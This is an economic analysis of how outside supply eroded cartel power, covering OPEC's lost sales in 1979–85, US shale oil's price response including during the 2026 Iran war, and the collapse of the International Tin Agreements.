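In practice, investment continued. According to Adelman's figures, countries outside the Middle East and the communist bloc, including a few OPEC members, had 89 billion barrels of proved reserves at the start of the 1960s. They produced 280 billion barrels over the next thirty years and ended the period with proved reserves of 263 billion.

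### How much of OPEC's loss came from outsiders

OPEC's output fell by 14.4 mb/d between 1979 and 1985, from 30.6 to 16.2, according to the Energy Information Administration. Over the same period, world output fell by 8.7 mb/d and output outside OPEC rose by 5.7, which together account for the whole loss. By this measure, falling demand explains about 60 percent of OPEC's loss and outside supply about 40 percent.

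The division changes a great deal with the choice of years.

| Period | Change in OPEC output (mb/d) | Change in world output | Change in outside output | Share of OPEC's loss due to outside supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–82 | −11.8 | −9.2 | +2.6 | 22% |
| 1982–85 | −2.6 | +0.5 | +3.1 | all of it |
| 1979–85 | −14.4 | −8.7 | +5.7 | 40% |
| 1973–85 | −14.4 | −1.7 | +12.8 | 88% |

Most of OPEC's lost sales came in the first three years, when demand fell sharply. Demand then stabilised, but OPEC kept losing sales because producers outside the group kept expanding. This second decline was smaller, but it may have done the group as much harm as the first because by 1985 OPEC had little room left to absorb further losses.

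Starting in 1973 instead of 1979 reverses the conclusion. World output grew by 7.0 mb/d between 1973 and 1979, and outsiders supplied all of it while OPEC's output stood still. A calculation that starts in 1979 misses this growth in outside supply, because by then OPEC had lost potential sales but not actual ones. Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Starting in 1979 explains why OPEC's sales fell so suddenly, but starting in 1973 better describes what outsiders gained over the whole period of high prices.

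World output is also an imperfect measure of demand. Companies were adding 1 to 2 mb/d to their stocks in 1979–80, so consumption fell by less than output did. Leaving out the Soviet Union and China makes less difference, as outside supply then accounts for 36 percent of the loss between 1979 and 1985.

OPEC's own price increases caused some of the fall in demand. Gately attributes the decline of 1979–82 to recession, the end of US price controls, and buyers' delayed response to both price increases. The 40 percent figure is not an estimate of leakage, because the recession reduced demand independently of any oil OPEC withheld.

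If outside output had stayed at its 1979 level and the price had been the same, OPEC could have sold 21.9 mb/d in 1985, 28 percent less than in 1979. Growth in outside output increased the loss to almost half.

Saudi Arabia's output fell by 6.1 mb/d, more than two fifths of this loss. Iran and Iraq, which were at war from 1980, lost another 3.0 mb/d between them. The war probably affected which members lost sales more than how much OPEC lost overall, because the other members had plenty of idle capacity to replace Iranian and Iraqi oil.

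### Whether high prices caused the growth

Most accounts hold that OPEC's high prices created competition for it. According to Borg, the prices set off a search for oil in almost every country and sped up work on earlier discoveries, some of which had not been worth developing before. Kemp, a Reuters analyst, and Kvadsheim, in *OPEC’s fading market power* (Norwegian Petroleum Museum, 2026), make the same argument.

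In *OPEC at High Noon 1974-1981* (1992), Adelman accepted that output outside OPEC had grown but denied that the higher price was the reason.

The earlier growth of outside supply gives his view some support. By Ismail's figures, outsiders added more than 12 mb/d between 1960 and 1973, when oil sold for $2 to $3 a barrel. They added about 0.9 mb/d a year in that period, compared with 1.1 mb/d a year in the twelve years after the first shock. Of the 5 mb/d that Kemp lists as the Soviet Union's gain since 1970, about 1.7 mb/d came before the price rose. Growth after 1973 therefore does not by itself show that the higher price caused it. But the earlier trend might not have continued at the old price, because output in the established US fields was already falling.

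The dates of the discoveries also support Adelman. Companies found Prudhoe Bay and the first large North Sea fields before 1973, so the high prices that followed cannot have prompted the search for them. But the fields still needed costly development before they could produce oil, and the price may have been decisive for that investment.

The Alaska pipeline looked profitable at the pre-1973 oil price when the companies planned it, but it might not have survived later cost increases without the higher price that followed. At the 1968 cost estimate, a 12 percent annual return on the investment would have required about $0.29 per barrel, assuming a flow of 1.2 mb/d. At the final cost of $7.9 billion, the same return required about $2.16 per barrel. That would have used up most of the pre-1973 price, before drilling, running costs or tax. General inflation accounts for some of the increase,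 so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

The evidence on North Sea costs is similar. MERIP reports that in 1974 the oil companies asked Britain to guarantee a price of at least $7 a barrel, roughly their average cost of production. If that was their true cost, most North Sea oil would have lost money at $3. But the companies had reason to overstate their costs when seeking a guarantee, and BP had started building at Forties when oil was still cheap.

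Another explanation is that the large oil companies expected OPEC governments to nationalise their fields. According to MERIP, they began moving investment elsewhere in the early 1960s, while prices were low and falling. By the middle of that decade they were investing more in industrialised countries than in the developing world. By the early 1980s, the United States and Western Europe produced 27 percent of the world's oil with only about 10 percent of its reserves, so companies were not just drilling where oil was most plentiful.

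Nationalisation can explain why companies wanted to leave OPEC countries, but its effect on what they built afterwards is harder to separate from the effect of price. The takeovers and the first price shock happened in the same few years, and higher prices provided much of the money. The 26 largest oil companies raised their annual investment from $25 billion in 1972 to almost $82 billion in 1979, and MERIP itself concludes that their move away from OPEC needed higher prices to succeed.

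Taxes weaken the link between the world price and what an investor earns. If a government takes $8 of a $10 price increase, the company keeps only $2, so the increase gives it less reason to invest than it would untaxed. Britain taxed North Sea oil lightly at first, added taxes by 1978 when profits proved large, and granted concessions after prices weakened in 1982.

Adelman went further in his 1986 comment on Gately's paper, arguing that a higher price could reduce supply in some countries. Their governments, he argued, expected prices to keep rising, so they overtaxed oil or held it back for later. When prices fell after 1981, many reversed course and output rose. Canada was his main example, though he was referring chiefly to its natural gas. Canadian oil output is at least consistent with his argument, since it fell from 1.8 mb/d in 1973 to 1.3 mb/d in 1982, then recovered slightly as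 prices declined.

Governments also wanted secure supplies, whatever the price. The embargo helped the Alaska pipeline through Congress, though Vice President Spiro Agnew had already cast the deciding Senate vote for it in July 1973, three months before the embargo. In 1975 US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a guaranteed minimum oil price of $7 a barrel, which Britain supported. This would have protected high-cost producers if OPEC had cut its price.

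These causes differed from country to country, so a single explanation for all outside supply is unlikely to be right. *The oil price and non-OPEC supplies* (Seymour, 1990), a study for the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, examined each country separately. It covered Britain, Norway, Egypt, Mexico, ten smaller producers, North America, the Soviet Union and China, and offered a new interpretation of how the price shocks had affected supply.

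The output figures up to 1979 also fit Adelman's claim fairly well. The Soviet Union, China and the North Sea added 6.0 mb/d in that period, equal to 86 percent of the net growth, and most of this came from state planning or from discoveries that companies had made before the price rose. Mexico is a mixed case. Its large discoveries came after 1973, but a state company developed them without the international firms, and the government was in debt and needed the money. The higher price probably still had some effect, because it made the oil more valuable to that government.

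The usual account, that high prices drew in outside supply, fits better after 1979. Growth then spread to many smaller producers with different governments and tax systems, which suggests a common cause, and the high price is the obvious candidate. The timing also matches the five to ten years it took to develop a new field.

High prices probably did little to start the expansion but a good deal to speed it up and sustain it. Even if they caused all of it, the response was modest. Non-OPEC output outside the Soviet Union and China grew 52 percent between 1973 and 1985, while the real price ended the period at two to three times its level before the shocks. That implies an elasticity of fringe supply of about 0.4 to 0.6 over twelve years, not far above the 0.31 that Golombek and colleagues estimated from later data. Outsiders did OPEC so much damage because the price rose a great deal and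 OPEC kept it high long enough for new fields to open.

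## Outside supply that responds within months: US shale oil

After the price shocks of the 1970s, new fields outside OPEC took five to ten years to open because companies first had to build platforms and pipelines. Shale oil, which US companies began to produce in large amounts around 2010, needs far less construction. A company can decide to drill a well and be selling oil from it a few months later. Outside supply therefore responds to high prices sooner than it used to, but a sudden shortage still develops faster than companies can add supply, as in the Iran war of 2026.

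### How shale wells work

In a conventional oilfield, oil flows to the well through porous rock. Shale and similar dense rocks hold oil in pores so small and poorly connected that almost none of it moves. To release it, a company drills down two or three kilometres, then turns the drill sideways and continues for several kilometres within the oil-bearing layer. A crew then pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock, and the sand keeps the cracks open. This last step is hydraulic fracturing, or fracking.

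Drilling a shale well takes a few weeks and fracking it takes a week or two, but waiting for crews and equipment usually stretches the whole job to several months. One well costs several million dollars, compared with about $5 billion for a large North Sea field at Adelman's rates. Companies generally know where the oil-bearing layer lies, so few wells come up dry.

A shale well's output peaks in its first months and typically falls by more than half within a year. This steep decline makes total output very sensitive to the rate of drilling. Suppose a region produces 9 mb/d. If its existing wells decline by 10 percent a year, the rate Adelman assumed, companies need 0.9 mb/d of new output each year to keep the total steady. If the wells decline by 35 percent, companies need 3.15 mb/d. Drilling 20 percent more wells than needed to keep output steady would then add about 0.6 mb/d in a year,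 compared with 0.2 mb/d at the 10 percent decline rate.

Shale output also falls quickly when drilling stops. North Sea companies kept pumping after the 1986 price collapse because they had already paid for their fields. A shale company has paid for its existing wells too, but their output soon declines, and it must decide again whether new wells are worth drilling. US output fell by about 0.6 mb/d in 2016, after the oil price had dropped by more than half.

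Companies sometimes drill a well and postpone the fracking, which is usually the more expensive part. They can bring these drilled-but-uncompleted wells into production within weeks, so the wells are a small reserve of quick supply. Producers also use up this reserve to save on drilling, so a shrinking reserve does not always mean that they are responding to a high price. Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026) reports that natural gas producers in Appalachia had reduced their stock of such wells below 500 for the first time since 2022, while gas price forecasts were falling.

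Hundreds of companies drill for shale oil, and most are too small to affect the world price. Mergers have made some larger, but even ExxonMobil, which bought the shale producer Pioneer Natural Resources in 2024, supplies only a few percent of the world's oil.

### US output since 2008

US crude output has almost tripled since 2008. In the table, the 2019 to 2024 figures come from EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*, the 2025 figure from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), and the latest month from Oil Market Daily's *At 13.99 Million Barrels a Day, U.S. Crude Output Edged Up* (2026).

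| Period | US crude output (mb/d) |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 5.0 |
| 2012 | 6.5 |
| 2015 | 9.4 |
| 2016 | 8.8 |
| 2019 | 12.3 |
| 2020 | 11.3 |
| 2021 | 11.3 |
| 2022 | 12.0 |
| 2023 | 12.9 |
| 2024 | 13.2 |
| 2025 | 13.7 |
| September 2026 | 14.0 |

These figures cover crude oil only. Broader measures include liquids separated from natural gas, which probably explains why The National put US growth since 2015 at more than 8 mb/d.

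Some of this oil does not come from shale. In February 2025, offshore fields in the Gulf of Mexico and fields in Alaska supplied 2.2 of the 13.2 mb/d, according to EIA's *Monthly Crude Oil and Natural Gas Production* (2025). The Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, the largest shale region, accounted for 48 percent of US output in 2025, the news agency ANI reported in *US Crude Oil Production Hits Record 13.6M bpd* (2026).

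Not all of the growth is a response to price. Output set a record in 2025 even though oil was cheaper than the year before, and ANI reports that the EIA attributes the record to more productive drilling. A study of how producers respond to price has to separate the effect of price from the effect of better technology.

### Estimates of how strongly shale responds

In *The Unconventional Oil Supply Boom*, Newell and Prest used data on more than 150,000 wells in Texas, North Dakota, California, Oklahoma and Colorado. They estimated separately how the oil price affected the number of wells drilled, the time from the start of drilling to first production, and the output of existing wells. Companies responded to price mostly by changing how many wells they drilled. A one percent price rise led them to drill 1.6 percent more shale wells and 1.3 percent more conventional ones. The additional wells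 were somewhat less productive, so the long-run elasticity of supply was lower, at about 1.2 for shale and 1.1 for conventional oil.

These two elasticities are almost the same, so shale did not make US producers much more sensitive to price in percentage terms. But a new shale well initially produces about ten times as much oil as a conventional one, and about five times as much over its life, so the same percentage increase in drilling yields far more oil. In Newell and Prest's simulations, the shale boom made the US response to a price change 13 times as large, measured in barrels.

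They also simulated what would happen if the price rose from $50 to $80 and stayed there. The last column of the table converts their results into elasticities, assuming that US output starts at 9 mb/d, about its level in 2015 and 2016.

| Time after the price rise | Extra US output (mb/d) | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 0.5 |
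| 5 years | 4.2 | 0.8 |

After 1973, private and state companies outside OPEC and the large communist producers took twelve years to reach a supply elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.6. On these estimates, US producers would reach that range in about two years. Even so, Newell and Prest reject the popular idea that the United States could replace OPEC as the "swing producer", a supplier that can raise output substantially within 30 to 90 days.

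Economists disagree about whether existing wells respond to price at all. Anderson, Kellogg and Salant argued in 2018 that underground pressure limits how fast oil can flow from a well, so its owner normally runs it at the maximum rate whatever the price. *Much ado about nothing* (2019), a paper on shale and the global supply curve, cites their conclusion that the price elasticity of supply should be zero. That can be true of existing wells even if drilling responds to price, and Newell and Prest found most of the response in drilling.

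Bjørnland, Nordvik and Rohrer, by contrast, studied wells in North Dakota and found that shale companies do adjust output from existing wells. The conflict with Newell and Prest seems to come mainly from how the studies treat expectations. A company that expects a higher price in a few months has reason to hold oil back now, so an estimate based only on today's price can miss its response. Adding the gap between today's price and the price for later delivery, which measures that expectation, accounts for most of the disagreement. This flexibility could weaken members' control over prices from month to month, but it matters less over several years because it mostly moves the same oil from one month to another.

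In *Shale Producers' Erosion of OPEC Market Power*, Volkmar studied outside supply as a whole. He applied the dominant-firm model that Golombek and colleagues had used to monthly data for 2006 to 2016, but let the slope of fringe supply change with drilling efficiency. Fringe supply was fairly inelastic at first and became steadily more elastic over the ten years, which sharply reduced OPEC's market power. Volkmar concluded that OPEC's refusal to cut output in 2014 need not have been an attack on shale, since OPEC would have had less reason to cut once it had less power over the price.

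The direction of this result is plausible, but the steady trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Drilling efficiency improved through most of the period, and because the model ties the slope of supply to efficiency, the slope tends to change gradually too. Volkmar reports that his equations explain more than 99 percent of the variation in output. Output series that trend upward often give such a close fit, even when the model is wrong about the cause. Golombek and colleagues had found non-OPEC supply becoming less responsive after 1998, but the data in their working paper end in 2009, before most of the growth in shale.

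### OPEC's market power before and after shale

The Landes and Posner formula shows roughly what these estimates mean for OPEC. The table keeps OPEC's share at 40 percent and the elasticity of demand at 0.34, as in Golombek and colleagues' working paper, and changes only the elasticity of fringe supply. The prices assume a marginal cost of $30.

| Outside supply | Elasticity | Lerner index | Price | Leakage |
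|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shale (Golombek and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.76 | $125 | 35% |
| A quarter responds like US shale, the rest as before | 0.53 | 0.61 | $76 | 48% |
| All of it responds like US shale (Newell and Prest) | 1.2 | 0.38 | $48 | 68% |

The middle row is the more realistic case after shale, because the United States produces only about a quarter of non-OPEC crude oil. Applying the shale elasticity to Norway, Brazil and every other outside producer would greatly exaggerate the change. In the middle row, OPEC's Lerner index falls by about a fifth, and outside producers replace almost half of any cut instead of about a third.

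The result depends partly on how buyers respond to price. *Cooperate or Compete?*, by Rioux, Al Jarboua and colleagues, cites estimates of demand elasticity from 0.01 to 0.58 and uses 0.25. With that value, the index falls from 0.92 to 0.70, a similar proportional loss, and leakage rises from 43 to 56 percent.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of estimate. Golombek and colleagues measured the response of all non-OPEC output, while Newell and Prest simulated the long-run response of US wells and found an elasticity of 1.1 even for conventional ones. If US supply was already that elastic in 2008, when it made up roughly an eighth of non-OPEC output, the rest of the fringe must have had an elasticity below 0.31. Allowing for this, the Lerner index after shale is about 0.66 and leakage about 44 percent. Shale still weakens OPEC, mostly by enlarging the responsive part of the fringe.

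Rioux and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method, simulating the world oil market from 2020 to 2030 with detailed supply curves for shale and conventional projects. Compared with a fully competitive market, Saudi Arabia gained nothing by acting alone to adjust its output and hold the price at a target, but under some assumptions it gained by doing so as part of a larger group.

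### The response to the 2026 war

The Iran war is the largest test so far of how quickly shale can replace missing oil. From March 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, forced producers there to shut wells. The EIA estimates that they lost an average of 8.5 mb/d from March to July, with a peak of 10.9 mb/d in May, and were still losing 4.8 mb/d in September. Brent, the main international oil price, averaged $114 a barrel in September and reached $131 on September 15, after attacks on a Saudi pipeline. The Gulf producers did not choose to cut output, but the effect on outsiders was similar to that of a deliberate cut, because others were selling less and the price was high.

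US output hardly moved at first. Weekly data for February put it at 13.70 mb/d, according to Trading Economics' *United States Crude Oil Production*. YCharts' *US Crude Oil Field Production (4-Week Average)* (2026) shows an average of 13.68 mb/d for the four weeks to May 22. Growth became visible over the summer, and output reached 13.99 mb/d in September. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Добыча нефти в США обновила исторический максимум* (2026), reports a weekly record of 14.01 mb/d for early November.

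The increase since February is therefore about 0.3 mb/d, or about 6 percent of the Middle Eastern oil still missing in September. From the prewar monthly peak of 13.87 mb/d, the increase is only about 0.1 mb/d.

Newell and Prest's estimates imply a somewhat larger response. The main US oil price, West Texas Intermediate, rose from an average of $65 in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). Scaling their six-month simulation to this price rise and today's output gives an increase of about 0.5 mb/d. The $84 average includes two months before the war, so prices rose more during the war and the true shortfall is probably larger.

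Offshore oil also accounts for part of the limited growth in US output. In the first half of 2026, output was 0.3 mb/d higher than a year earlier, and the Gulf of Mexico supplied 0.2 mb/d of that increase. The EIA attributes the Gulf's growth mainly to four large projects that started production in 2025, before the war.

Drilling also increased less than the estimates would suggest. In late September companies were running 599 rigs, 50 more than a year before, or a rise of 9 percent, according to Tretbar (2026), in *News From the Oil Patch; Crude production to new records*. With a drilling elasticity of 1.6, the higher price should eventually lead companies to drill about 50 percent more wells. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the rig count includes gas rigs and a modern rig can drill more wells in a year than an older one, but the gap between them is large.

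One likely reason is that producers did not expect the high price to last. A well started in the summer of 2026 would sell most of its early output in 2027. In September, the EIA still forecast an average Brent price of $74 for 2027, $5 above the 2025 average. It raised the forecast to $84 in October. A company that believed the earlier forecast had little reason to drill many more wells, however high the price was at the time. A cartel that kept the price high for years would give shale producers a better reason to expand than a war that might end at any time.

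The EIA expects US output to average 14.3 mb/d in 2027, about 4 percent more than in 2025. Compared with a 39 percent rise in the Brent price between 2025 and 2026, that increase implies a supply elasticity of only about 0.1. Some of the forecast growth is not from shale, since the EIA (2026) expects two conventional projects to raise Alaskan output by 13 percent in 2027.

### Investors and the best acreage

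Shale companies may also have become less responsive to prices than they were when Newell and Prest collected their data. During the 2010s, many of them spent more on drilling than they earned and raised the difference from lenders and shareholders. After the price collapse of 2020, investors pressed them to pay dividends and buy back shares instead. In a March 2022 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 59 percent of oil executives said investor pressure was the main reason publicly traded producers were holding back growth despite high prices.

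The output figures fit this explanation. In 2018, when Brent averaged about $71, US output grew by 1.6 mb/d. In 2022, when Brent averaged about $100, output grew by only 0.7 mb/d, followed by 0.9 mb/d in 2023. Shortages of labour and equipment after the pandemic probably account for some of the difference. Investors' caution has slowed shale's response to higher prices but has not ended it, because companies seeking profits will still drill wells that pay enough.

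A cartel can benefit as much from limits on outsiders' financing as from outsiders' high costs. In Rioux and colleagues' simulations of a competitive market, reducing the money available to the oil industry raised the revenues of low-cost producers such as Saudi Arabia.

Geology limits shale growth in the longer term. Companies tend to drill their best sites first, so later wells cost more or produce less unless technology improves. North Dakota, an early centre of the boom, pumped about 1.5 mb/d at its peak in 2019 but only 1.1 mb/d in February 2025. Growth is now concentrated in a small area. New Mexico's output rose by 0.15 mb/d in the year to February 2025, according to the EIA, while total US output rose by 0.06 mb/d, so output in the rest of the country fell.

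National output keeps setting records because companies extract more from each well, so depletion does not yet show in the total. But the industry now depends heavily on the Permian, where executives told the Dallas Fed in March 2026 that they needed an average of $63 to $69 a barrel to break even. If Permian output starts to decline as North Dakota's has, the most responsive part of non-OPEC supply will shrink.

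### Whether shale caps the oil price

Some analysts argue that shale puts a ceiling on the price of oil. When the price rises above the cost of a new shale well, companies drill more, and the additional oil brings the price back down. Gideon Bornstein, Per Krusell and Sergio Rebelo make a more careful version of this argument. In their model of the world oil market, estimated from company data for 1970 to 2015, prices become less volatile as fracking's share of output grows. In VoxEU's *Oil markets, fracking, and the global economy*, they predict that fracking will bring "a new era of lower, more stable oil prices" once it supplies a sizeable fraction of the world's oil.

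In practice, shale has not put a firm ceiling on oil prices. Brent averaged about $110 a barrel from 2011 to 2013 while shale output was growing fast, and it did not fall sharply until the second half of 2014. Over the first eight months of 2026, the US price averaged $15 to $21 a barrel more than Permian producers needed to break even.

Shale cannot put a true ceiling on the oil price, because shale companies cannot supply unlimited amounts at the same cost. Even in Newell and Prest's simulation, a price of $80 instead of $50 adds only 4.2 mb/d after five years, about 5 percent of world crude output. If members withheld much more than that, the price could stay above $80 unless buyers cut their purchases or other outside producers made up the difference.

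Bornstein and colleagues could still be right despite high prices in 2026, because prices might have risen further without shale. The additional US oil since February is about 0.4 percent of world output. If the short-run elasticity of demand is 0.1, September's price would have been about 4 percent, or $4 to $5 a barrel, higher without it. Shale's larger contribution was the oil it was already producing when the war began. Without that oil, the world would have entered the war with less supply or with a higher price that had already increased supply elsewhere.

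## New low-cost producers and released stockpiles: tin outside the international agreements

Oil from the North Sea and from US shale cost more to produce than most of OPEC's, so a low price could discourage new investment in it. Brazil, the most important new tin producer outside the international agreements, had the lowest costs in the world. The agreements also faced competition from smuggled tin and from a US government stockpile, neither of which required new mines.

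### How the agreements supported the price

The International Tin Council supported the price of tin under six successive International Tin Agreements from 1956 until October 24, 1985, when it defaulted with liabilities of about £900 million.

Producing and consuming countries both belonged to the Council, and each group held half the votes. The Council set floor and ceiling prices for tin. It also kept a buffer stock, a reserve of tin and cash that it used to buy tin near the floor and sell it near the ceiling. When buying was not enough to hold the floor, the Council limited how much each producing member could export. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, reports that the Council used export limits for more than a quarter of its active life and the buffer stock for more than three quarters.

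Quotas can limit how much tin is mined, while a buffer stock only stores tin that has already been produced. In *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, Rogers (1990) explains that during a long price decline, a Council that is slow to lower the floor spends all its cash on tin it cannot sell without pushing the price down further. Its only remaining defence is then quotas, which bind only the producing members.

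### How much of the world's tin the members mined

When the agreements began, their members mined around 90 percent of the world's tin, according to Rogers. Mallory reports that the Council controlled 74 percent in 1980 and 52 percent in 1984.

The fall from 90 to 74 percent may come mostly from differences in which countries the figures include. Witzig's *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, a report for the US Bureau of Mines, lists output by country for 1978. By his figures, the seven producing members mined 88 percent of the tin produced outside China and the Soviet Union, but only 68 percent of the world total. The early figure of 90 percent therefore probably leaves out the communist countries, while Mallory counts China among the large producers. Measured consistently, the members' share may have changed little before 1980 and then fallen steeply.

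The table's figures come from de Castro, in *Structural Changes in Metals Demand*, and also leave out the communist countries. Output is in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand (members throughout) | Bolivia (member until 1982) | Brazil (never a member) | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 88.1 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 28.8 | 137.7 |
| 1970 | 114.7 | 30.1 | 3.8 | 35.1 | 183.7 |
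| 1980 | 127.6 | 27.5 | 6.9 | 39.2 | 201.2 |
| 1985 | 75.9 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 40.0 | 158.5 |

The "other countries" include some smaller members, such as Australia, Nigeria and Zaire, as well as outsiders.

Brazil never joined the international tin agreements, although Witzig wrote in 1981 that it apparently considered its industry developed enough to join the Sixth Agreement, which took effect the following year. Apart from Australia, which changed from consumer to producer, no new producing country joined the second, third or fourth agreements. The list of parties to the Fifth Agreement in the UK Parliament's *International Tin Agreement, 1975* includes Bolivia and the United States but neither Brazil nor China. In the United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982), the signature spaces for all four countries are blank.

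Bolivia left because it wanted a higher floor price. It had the highest costs of the large producers because its tin lies in hard rock at high altitude. Its departure reduced the members' share of output but did not add to supply, since Bolivian output was already falling.

In 1980 the four largest members mined 77 percent of the tin in the table. By 1985 the three that remained members mined 48 percent, a fall of 29 percentage points. Bolivia's exit accounts for about 10 of those points and Brazil's growth for about 8. The other 11 come almost entirely from lower output in the original four countries. As with OPEC after 2023, the members' own cuts directly caused some of their lost share.

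In the late 1950s China sold tin to the Soviet Union, which resold much of it in the West. These sales helped push the price below the floor in 1958, and the buffer stock ran out of money. Soviet exports almost stopped in the early 1960s as relations with China worsened. By the late 1970s China was mining about 20,000 tonnes a year and exporting 4,000 to 5,000 tonnes of it, so it was a smaller competitor than Brazil would become.

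The loss of coverage after 1980 reduced what members could gain by raising the price. Witzig cites a short-run supply elasticity of 0.42 and demand elasticity estimates between 0.1 and 0.5. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, the formula for residual demand implies that members with a 74 percent share lose 0.55 percent of their sales for each one percent rise in price, so a higher price increases their revenue. With a 52 percent share they lose 0.96 percent, and their revenue hardly changes. Leakage, the share of the members' cut in output that outsiders replace, rises from 27 to 40 percent. If the demand elasticity is 0.5, a higher price in 1984 would have reduced the members' revenue. These are short-run figures, and outsiders could respond much more over several years.

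### Brazil's entry

Brazil mined 6,645 tonnes of tin in 1979 and 44,000 tonnes in 1988, when it was the world's largest producer. The company Paranapanema produced about 70 percent of Brazil's tin in 1985. Its president, Octavio Lacombe, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Producer Says Tin Prices Should Fall* that the company started work in the Amazon in 1969 and began commercial production in 1971, when Brazil was still importing tin from Bolivia. Brazil was exporting by 1978, and its output then grew by as much as 35 percent a year.

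The entry lag from the start of work to the first commercial tin was only two years. Brazil then took about fourteen more years to become the second-largest producer outside the communist countries, so the members had plenty of warning.

Brazil stayed out of the Fifth Agreement because it feared that export limits would damage a young industry. The Council based each country's quota on its output or exports over the last four quarters without controls. If Brazil had joined the 1982 controls with a quota based on its 1980 output and then made the same 40 percent cut as the members, it could have exported only about 4,100 tonnes a year. As an outsider, it exported 14,278 tonnes in 1984.

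A supported price is especially valuable to a producer with low costs and no quota. In the 1970s, the highest-cost producers had costs three times those of the lowest-cost producers, according to Rogers. Suppose a Brazilian mine spends $4,000 a tonne and a mine in a member country $8,000, and each can produce 100 tonnes. Lacombe put the Council's minimum price at $12,000 a tonne and thought it would settle at about $9,000 without support.

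| | Tonnes sold with support | Profit at $12,000 | Tonnes sold without support | Profit at $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mine | 100 | $800,000 | 100 | $500,000 |
| Member's mine, with exports cut by 40 percent | 60 | $240,000 | 100 | $100,000 |

Both mines earn more with the agreement, but the Brazilian mine gains $300,000 and the member's mine only $140,000. The Brazilian company can also put its profit into new mines and sell everything they produce. The member has little reason to invest, since its mine is already working below capacity.

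De Castro concludes that the high price encouraged companies to develop large mines in countries that had not been important producers, especially Brazil. The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*, by a former Ontario mining official, gives the same explanation. The price rose from $3,700 a ton in 1972 to $16,700 in 1981–82.

Brazil might have become a large producer even without the agreements. Paranapanema went to the Amazon three years before the steep rise in price began. Brazilian output also grew by 17,500 tonnes between 1985 and 1988, after price support had ended and the price had fallen, at its lowest point, by more than half. In March 1986 tin sold for less than £4,000 a tonne, which was below the average cost of production in every country except Brazil. The supported price probably sped up Brazil's expansion, but the country's best deposits were worth mining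 at almost any likely price.

Rogers argues that the agreements protected high-cost mines and made it hard for new producers to enter, and that output from low-cost mines expanded only after the collapse. This reasonably describes member countries, where quotas based on past exports left little room for new mines. It does not fit Brazil, whose output almost quadrupled between 1980 and 1985 while the agreement was still in force. Rogers is right, though, that the high price kept expensive mines open. Without the high price, Brazil's growth would probably have displaced more Bolivian tin and less tin from the lower-cost members.

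### The US stockpile

The United States, which mined almost no tin, built up a reserve of it for wartime. By 1955 it held 350,000 tonnes, about two years of world consumption and, in Mallory's view, far more than the country could need. It began selling the surplus in 1962 and had sold 183,706 tonnes, more than a year of world mine output, by the end of 1989.

A stockpile can add to outside supply without the delay of opening a new mine. Its owner has already paid for the metal and can deliver it as soon as a buyer appears. But the owner can sell each tonne only once, whereas a new mine adds to supply every year.

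The effect of American stockpile sales on the agreements depended on their timing. By Witzig's figures, the United States sold about 95,000 tonnes between 1962 and 1968 and another 40,000 in the year to mid-1974. Almost three quarters of all its sales to 1989 came in these two periods, when tin was scarce and expensive for much of the time. In 1960, mines had produced only 138,500 tonnes, while consumption was 165,000. After talks with the Council, the United States agreed in 1966 to moderate its sales if they conflicted with the buffer stock's operations. Smith and Schink concluded in 1976 that the American stockpile had done more to stabilise the price than the much smaller buffer stock.

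Sales in the early 1980s did more harm to the Council, because tin was no longer scarce. Between 1981 and 1983 the United States sold 13,000 tonnes, about a quarter of the amount the Council bought for its buffer stock in 1982 and 1983. In effect, the Council was spending its limited cash to take American tin off the market.

Sales from the United States stockpile in the early 1980s were too small to explain a surplus that had been growing since 1978. Some accounts treat the stockpile as an important cause of the collapse, which Mallory calls an exaggeration. The United States sold only 740 tonnes in 1984 and 1985 combined. It had permission to sell up to 20,000 more, which probably lowered the price somewhat because traders knew the tin might be sold.

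### Smuggled tin

Smugglers in Southeast Asia put about 14,000 tonnes of tin on the market in 1984, roughly as much as Brazil exported that year. Much of it came from member countries that were supposed to be limiting their exports.

Mallory classes tin smuggling as cheating. It also resembles outside supply, because the smugglers, unlike the governments, had not accepted the quotas. Either way, tin reached buyers without counting against any country's limit. Export controls work only if a government can control its borders. Many tin producers were small operators who could dig and sell ore in small lots. When a quota left them with tin they could not legally export, they had a strong reason to sell it to a smuggler.

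Tin smuggling began before the 1980s. Witzig reports that some producers had evaded the controls of 1968–69 and 1973, even though those controls were mild, and that black-market tin was still adding significantly to supply when he wrote. Under the much tighter controls that began in 1982, members cut their exports by almost 40 percent for three years, so more miners had tin they could not sell legally.

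Brazilian exports and smuggled tin together came to about 28,500 tonnes in 1984, more than half of the 51,700 tonnes by which Malaysian, Indonesian and Thai output fell between 1980 and 1985. The comparison is rough because the official output figures may omit some of the smuggled ore, in which case the members cut output by less than those figures show.

### Outside supply and the other causes of collapse

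The Council's trouble began with weak demand. De Castro's three-year averages show world consumption falling from a peak of 243,000 tonnes in 1973 to 210,000 in 1983. Most of the decline was in the industrialised countries. De Castro estimates that slower economic growth explains about 70 percent of the shift in those countries from rising consumption before 1973 to falling consumption afterwards. The rest came from a faster decline in tin used per dollar of economic output.

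Some of that decline came from substitution. The largest use of tin was tinplate, a thin tin-coated steel used to make cans. By about 1980 aluminium had taken some 60 percent of the market for drinks-can bodies and almost all of the market for their lids. To a can maker, aluminium was another source of supply outside the agreement. A high tin price encouraged the switch, but Rogers found little evidence that the much lower price after 1985 attracted new customers. Either price had been a minor reason for the switch, or manufacturers that had changed their equipment did not think it worth changing back.

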